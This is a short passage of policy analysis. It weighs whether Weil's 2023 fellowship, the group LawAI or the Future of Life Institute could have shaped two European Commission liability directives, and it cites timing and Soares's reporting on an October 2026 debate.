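Weil's work can't have prompted either directive, since the Commission proposed both about nine months before Weil's 2023 fellowship. American scholars could have influenced later negotiations, and LawAI has a team working on European law, but Soares mentions neither the scholars nor the team when reporting on the October 2026 debate. The closest connection is through the Future of Life Institute, a small donor to LawAI. Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, has discussed the liability gaps publicly.
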